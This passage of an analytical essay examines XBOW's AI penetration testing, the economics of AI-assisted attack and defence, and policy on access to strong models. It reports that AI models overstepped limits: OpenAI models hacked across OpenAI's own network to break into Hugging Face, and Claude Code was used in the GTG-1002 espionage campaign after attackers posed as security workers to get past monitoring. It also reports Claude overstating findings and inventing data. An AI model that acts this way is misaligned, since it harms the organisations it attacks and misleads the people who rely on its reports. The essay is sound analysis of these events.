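Lin and colleagues compare $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version came seventh and only 55% of its reports were valid. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. The test was also shorter than a normal engagement of one or two weeks, and the university's IT staff knew about it and allowed actions they would otherwise have blocked. With ten people and one run of each version, the exact rankings don't mean much.

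The study supports Waisman's decision to leave benchmarks for live targets. On a set of capture-the-flag tasks, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 did about as well as a simpler agent with the same model (49% against 46%). On the live network, it beat half of the professionals, while the simpler agent beat none.

The models in that study are now more than a year old, and later ones are much better at hacking. Ziegler (2026), in *GPT-5.5*, tested several on open source applications, using a version of each that had a known flaw. GPT-5 missed 40% of the flaws, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 missed 18% and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. GPT-5.5 did better without the source code than GPT-5 did with it. Ziegler doesn't say how many flaws the test contained or how many false positives the models reported, and a newer model's training data may have described some of the flaws. XBOW was also a partner of OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5.

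Outside tests also showed that GPT-5.5 was a clear improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that it solved more of the harder scenarios than GPT-5.4, at a lower cost per success. Ziegler's description of its hacking as "Mythos-like", a reference to a restricted Anthropic model, has less support. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* describes a test of exploiting flaws in browsers and similar software. Mythos averaged 9.9 points out of 16 and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.5, though Mythos did get occasional human hints.

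### What is left for people

Waisman told theCUBE in March 2026 that language models now behave like human penetration testers, "at the same skill level". He still sees a role for people, mainly in strategy and creativity. In 2025 he hoped people would use the time AI saves them to explore "frontier vulnerability classes", or kinds of flaw that nobody understands well yet.

XBOW's work on Google's Chrome browser illustrates the strategic part. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026), Dolan-Gavitt and AI agents took six days in August 2026 to combine three previously unknown flaws into an attack that could take over a Windows computer when its user opened a web page. Google fixed the flaws and paid its top reward of $250,000. The agents searched Chrome's code, tested ideas and wrote first drafts of the exploit. XBOW's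 researchers chose the targets, challenged the agents' results and decided which pieces to join.

Dolan-Gavitt estimates that the same job would once have taken four people six to nine months. XBOW spent about $40,000 on AI for the six days, so this time the reward easily covered the computing cost. But the company had been working on Chrome since January, and its first complete attack took two months. Planning also helped, because the team had built the exploit from interchangeable parts and kept spares. When it turned out that Google already knew about one of the flaws, the team could replace it.

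The Bing flaws fit Waisman's view of creativity, since he says that none of them was a new kind of flaw and that the basic method was a decade old. It is less clear how long people will keep their advantage in creativity. In 2024 de Moor thought the hardest of XBOW's 104 challenges called for human creativity. Two years later, Codex with GPT-5.5 solved all but five of the 104 over two attempts, including at least three of the eight hard ones.

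## What AI does to attack and defence

Attackers can use the same models that power XBOW's product. Waisman told theCUBE in March 2026 that he expects this to favour attackers at first, making them faster and more accurate before most companies are ready. AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, he said, while security teams still mostly work at human speed. It also gives attackers more software to attack, because many people now produce code by describing what they want to a model (vibe coding). He concludes that defenders can catch up only by testing their software continuously with AI.

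"Obviously this is our business," he said while making this argument. SiliconANGLE's *Offensive security is entering a full-fledged ‘chaos phase’* (2026) discloses that XBOW sponsored the interview and says that sponsors have no editorial control. It also reports that XBOW had recently raised $120 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion.

### The chaos phase

In *The Chaos Phase*, an XBOW essay from October 2025, de Moor forecast that a "chaos phase" would begin within 24 months. In this period, AI-equipped attackers would move faster than most defenders, and successful intrusions would spike to an unprecedented level. His reasoning is mainly economic. Skilled hackers used to be scarce, so a sophisticated attack was worthwhile only if it promised a large return. If a model can supply the skill, the main limit is the price of computing, which is falling. De Moor expects defenders to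 catch up eventually, provided they automate too.

The essay's remedy would do little to address the early signs of chaos it cites, which include a 4,151% rise in phishing and a deepfake attack every five minutes, both figures from security vendors. Testing a company's web applications every hour would not stop its staff from receiving phishing emails.

There is better evidence that the time to exploitation is short, although Waisman gave no figure when theCUBE's Dave Vellante asked for one. Ziegler wrote in March 2026 that attackers were exploiting roughly 30% of vulnerabilities on or before the day of disclosure. He must mean 30% of exploited vulnerabilities, since attackers never use the great majority. The figure matters because a company can't install a fix that doesn't exist yet. But it describes 2025 and doesn't show that AI was responsible.

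Waisman gives less evidence about AI-written code. He says applications are multiplying and growing, and that sales and marketing staff now also write code. He doesn't say whether AI makes more mistakes per line than people do, but his argument doesn't depend on that, since twice as much code of the same quality would contain about twice as many flaws. He also worries about people with little technical knowledge who give AI agents such as OpenClaw wide access to their systems.

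At the RSAC conference in March 2026, Waisman, Dave Aitel of OpenAI and Jason Haddix of the security firm Arcanum discussed why defenders would be slower than attackers to adopt the same tools. Ciccone (2026) summarises the discussion for XBOW in *How CISOs can close the AI security gap before it widens*. Attackers tend to work in small teams that experiment freely, while companies have procurement cycles, compliance duties and internal politics. This seems right, but it also applies to XBOW's product, which companies have to procure like any other.

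The panel expected attacks to look familiar but come faster and in greater numbers. It gave the example of a previously unknown flaw in Apple's iOS that a state-backed group had exploited. Two less skilled groups copied the exploit, used AI to write the software around it and sold the result for a fraction of the price. XBOW's *The Next Six Months of Offensive Security*, a white paper based on the panel, also says that AI will change the economics of attacks without giving attackers wholly new methods.

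### The GTG-1002 campaign

Waisman's main example of a real attack is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It got into a handful of them.

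Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It explored the targets' systems, looked for flaws, tested them and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and built the framework that directed Claude. They also decided when to move from exploring to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. Anthropic counts perhaps four to six such decisions in each campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes.

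Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, claiming to have passwords that didn't work or secrets that turned out to be public. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* observes that attackers may have the same trouble trusting AI as defenders do. But XBOW built its validators to deal with this problem, and a well-funded group could build something similar.

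In *Autonomous Offense IRL*, published the day after Anthropic's announcement, Waisman (2025) called the campaign "clear evidence that the game has changed". He wrote that the agent had fired thousands of requests per second. Anthropic had originally given that rate in its summary, but corrected it that same day to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second". Waisman's post still has the old figure, which is too high by a factor of hundreds or more. He also lists creating phishing kits among Claude's tasks, which Anthropic doesn't mention.

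The corrected rate is still faster than a person could manage, but Forrester points out that companies have dealt for years with bots that send requests at inhuman speed. GTG-1002 was new in how much the software decided from one request to the next, and the correction doesn't affect that.

Waisman also doubted the story. He thought it unlikely that a real Chinese state group would rely on a standard Anthropic model, since it would know that Anthropic watches for attacks and learns from them. He thought it naive to assume that advanced states had not already built their own hacking systems, which would leave no trail for outsiders to follow.

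The first doubt is reasonable. Anthropic says it has high confidence in the attribution, but its report includes no evidence that an outsider could check. A state group might still risk exposure to get a better model, and these attackers did break into several targets before Anthropic stopped them. If Waisman is right that they were less skilled than a state group, his wider argument is stronger, because AI would have made a campaign of this size possible for more people. His claim about secret state systems is also plausible, but he offers no evidence for it.

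Waisman also takes the campaign as proof that traditional penetration testing is no longer enough. This claim is harder to judge because Anthropic doesn't name the victims or the flaws. More frequent testing might have helped the victims find and fix the flaws that let the attackers in. But much of the damage came later, when Claude used stolen passwords on internal systems, and a test of a company's web applications doesn't cover most of that activity.

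### How much of an attack AI can run alone

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was more cautious about what AI could do. The passages Ziegler quotes say that nobody had reported AI carrying out an attack autonomously from start to finish, and that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". The systems ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors.

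Ziegler replied that this was true of general-purpose AI but not of systems built for hacking. He cited XBOW's 48-step attack and a benchmark exercise in which the system took 17.5 minutes to get past the encryption on a website's cookie. The report had estimated that agents could complete software tasks that take an expert about 30 minutes, and that by 2030 they might complete tasks that take several days. Ziegler thinks this is the wrong measure for hacking, because XBOW splits a long job into hundreds of tasks that would each take an expert about 30 minutes.

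He also conceded that the report described a whole attack, in which the intruder gets in, spreads through the network, stays there and takes data, while XBOW works within an agreed scope and stops once it has proved a vulnerability. Ziegler argues that both require the same abilities and that the gap is closing.

The repeated attempts that XBOW relies on may work less well in a real attack. XBOW can fail often because the customer has invited it. An intruder who has to stay hidden can't retry as freely, because each failure is another chance to be noticed. GTG-1002 had a similar problem, since its sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect it.

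But Ziegler was right about the direction. Fortune (2026) reported that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 first had to hack their way across OpenAI's own network, which is much closer to the kind of attack the report was about.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

More than 100,000 software flaws had entered the public record for 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

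The share of recorded flaws known to be used in attacks has held steady, but the total has grown much larger. Ziegler puts the number of flaws published in 2025 at more than 48,000, and 1.4% of that is about 670. The same share of 100,000 is 1,400. So attackers seem to be using about twice as many flaws as before, which fits Waisman's warning. But nearly 99% of recorded flaws have not led to a known attack, so a company that treats all of them as urgent will waste most of its effort.

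Fixing flaws is harder than finding them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. VulnCheck reviewed the ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). This means about 4% had been fixed. Some of the reports may be recent, but in XBOW's smaller HackerOne campaign, owners had also yet to fix most of the flaws they accepted.

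When developers are already fixing as many flaws as they can, finding more makes a company safer only if it helps them choose more important ones to fix. Suppose a company's tests find ten flaws a week and its developers can fix ten. If a better tool finds 30, the developers still fix ten, and the list of known but unfixed flaws grows by 20 a week.

Waisman's case for proof of exploitation partly answers this, although proof alone doesn't show how serious a flaw is. He seems to recognise that limit in an interview with the podcast Unsupervised Learning. According to XBOW's *A Conversation with Nico Waisman*, he said security teams need an accurate model of their systems, including where the sensitive data is and how far an intruder could spread. Agents could then use it to decide what to test first and which findings need immediate action.

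Testing code as soon as it changes also helps. Waisman told theCUBE that XBOW planned to test each change to a customer's code, with a release due around the middle of 2026. A developer who wrote the code that morning can probably fix it quickly, and if the fix comes before the code ships, attackers never get to use the flaw. The best argument for continuous testing is that it keeps new flaws off the list. It does less for old code, and a test that looks only at what changed could miss flaws in how new and old code interact.

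The maintainers in Anthropic's ledger also differ from XBOW's customers. Many open source projects depend on volunteers who never asked for the reports, while a company that pays for a test controls its own code and has usually decided to act on the results. The ledger therefore probably overstates the repair problem for XBOW's customers.

The RSAC panel accepted that finding flaws is not enough. Ciccone reports that the panel advised security chiefs to speed up repairs as well as detection, partly with AI, and to give every critical issue an owner and a deadline. It also recommended older remedies, such as removing unused passwords and keeping an accurate list of systems exposed to the internet. Most of this advice would be sound even if AI attacks grew more slowly than the panel expected.

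Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, also think AI may favour attackers first. Their evidence is not wholly independent of XBOW, since they cite its HackerOne ranking, but they say more about how defenders might recover. They describe four overlapping phases:

- AI makes expert vulnerability research faster and opens it to more people.
- Companies turn that research into a routine operation, which the authors call VulnOps.
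- Software makers build discovery and automatic repair into development, so that they patch flaws before release.
- Organisations use AI to patch the software they run, without waiting for its maker.

XBOW's plan for continuous testing covers the second phase and part of the third. The larger gains for defenders come from automatic repair, which XBOW's testing doesn't provide. But a patch can break a program or fail to work with other software, and it is unclear who is liable if a customer installs one without the maker's approval. Adkins and colleagues call all four phases speculation.

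### Who should have the strongest models

If attackers will benefit from AI before defenders do, one response is to give defenders the best models before anyone else. Anthropic did this with Mythos, which it limited to selected researchers, vetted vendors and the partners in a programme called Glasswing. Waisman and de Moor argued against this policy on 23 April 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

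They describe Anthropic's aim as reducing harm and giving defenders a head start. Anthropic had argued in its account of GTG-1002 that the abilities attackers misuse are also crucial for defence. That didn't mean everyone should get every model at once. A head start makes sense if defenders need time to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool.

Waisman and de Moor reply that the head start will be short, because other people will rediscover, leak or copy the capability. Meanwhile, a regional hospital or a company with a part-time security lead goes without it. They prefer broad access with identity checks, guardrails against obvious misuse and an audit trail, and they compare this to gun licensing.

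Their historical example is vendor-sec, an invitation-only mailing list where software vendors and a few researchers shared flaws in secret until fixes were ready. They write that flaws leaked and that the list protected insiders at everyone else's expense. They believe the debate over disclosure was settled against such private groups.

The history is less one-sided than that. Vendor-sec did close in 2011 after a break-in, but Linux distributors replaced it with another private list, which keeps flaws secret for at most 14 days. They evidently still saw some value in a short head start.

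The comparison also has a basic weakness. Vendor-sec shared details of particular flaws, which anyone who read a leaked message could use. Mythos runs on computers that its provider controls, so Anthropic can monitor its use and cut people off, and a thief would have to steal the model itself. Waisman and de Moor's point about rivals is stronger, since no access policy at Anthropic can stop another company from building an equal model. They cited GPT-5.5 as proof that one already had, but Mythos was still well ahead in the later test on browser flaws.

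OpenAI's policy was also less open than they suggested. They wrote both that GPT-5.5 was "open to everyone" in ChatGPT and Codex and that every user was a registered company, which can't both be true of the same service. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access. The ordinary model refuses to write an exploit for a published flaw. OpenAI gives vetted defenders a version that will write one for use in an authorised environment. For penetration testing of live systems, OpenAI points to GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was then in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure.

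Both companies restrict the use of their models for hacking. Anthropic restricted access to its model, while OpenAI released its model widely but limited what it will do for different users. OpenAI's approach lets a hospital apply for help with defensive work, which brings it closer to what Waisman and de Moor want. But the hospital would not have had the full offensive tool in May 2026 either.

GTG-1002 is a useful test of their faith in checks and records. The attackers pretended to be doing legitimate security work, and Anthropic's monitoring caught them only after they had broken into several organisations. Stronger identity checks might have stopped them earlier, though a state can set up a convincing company. If Waisman is right that skilled state groups avoid monitored models, neither company's policy will affect them much. The choice of policy matters more for ordinary criminals,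 who are less likely to have a good model of their own.

XBOW had a commercial interest in the answer. Waisman and de Moor disclosed that XBOW was an OpenAI partner, and promised that customers could run tests with GPT-5.5 as soon as OpenAI made it available to other companies' software. But some people without that interest agree with them. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the Hugging Face incident was the strongest evidence yet that uneven access to models makes it harder for people to secure software.

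Anthropic's record of reported and fixed flaws supports both sides of the argument over access. Thousands of reported flaws are still open, so it would be risky to give attackers a tool that can find the same ones. But the small number of fixes also suggests that a head start helps defenders little unless many more people work on repairs, and broader access might bring in some of those people.

### What Waisman expects next

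Waisman told theCUBE that continuous testing would become standard practice for security chiefs, and that compliance standards such as PCI, which covers card payments, were also moving towards it. Jon Oltsik, one of the interviewers, expected cyber insurers to demand it too. Either change would bring customers to XBOW, whether or not continuous testing had proved better than the alternatives.

He also expects the range of targets to grow. In March he said XBOW would start to attack AI systems as well as web applications, because companies were now connecting agents to their own data and tools. In the Unsupervised Learning interview he added browsers, firmware (the software built into devices) and kernels (the core of an operating system). XBOW's Chrome exploit in August showed that its browser work was already well advanced.

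De Moor's 24 months end in October 2027. The rise in exploited flaws fits his forecast so far, but it can't confirm the spike in successful intrusions he predicted, because attackers might use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands.
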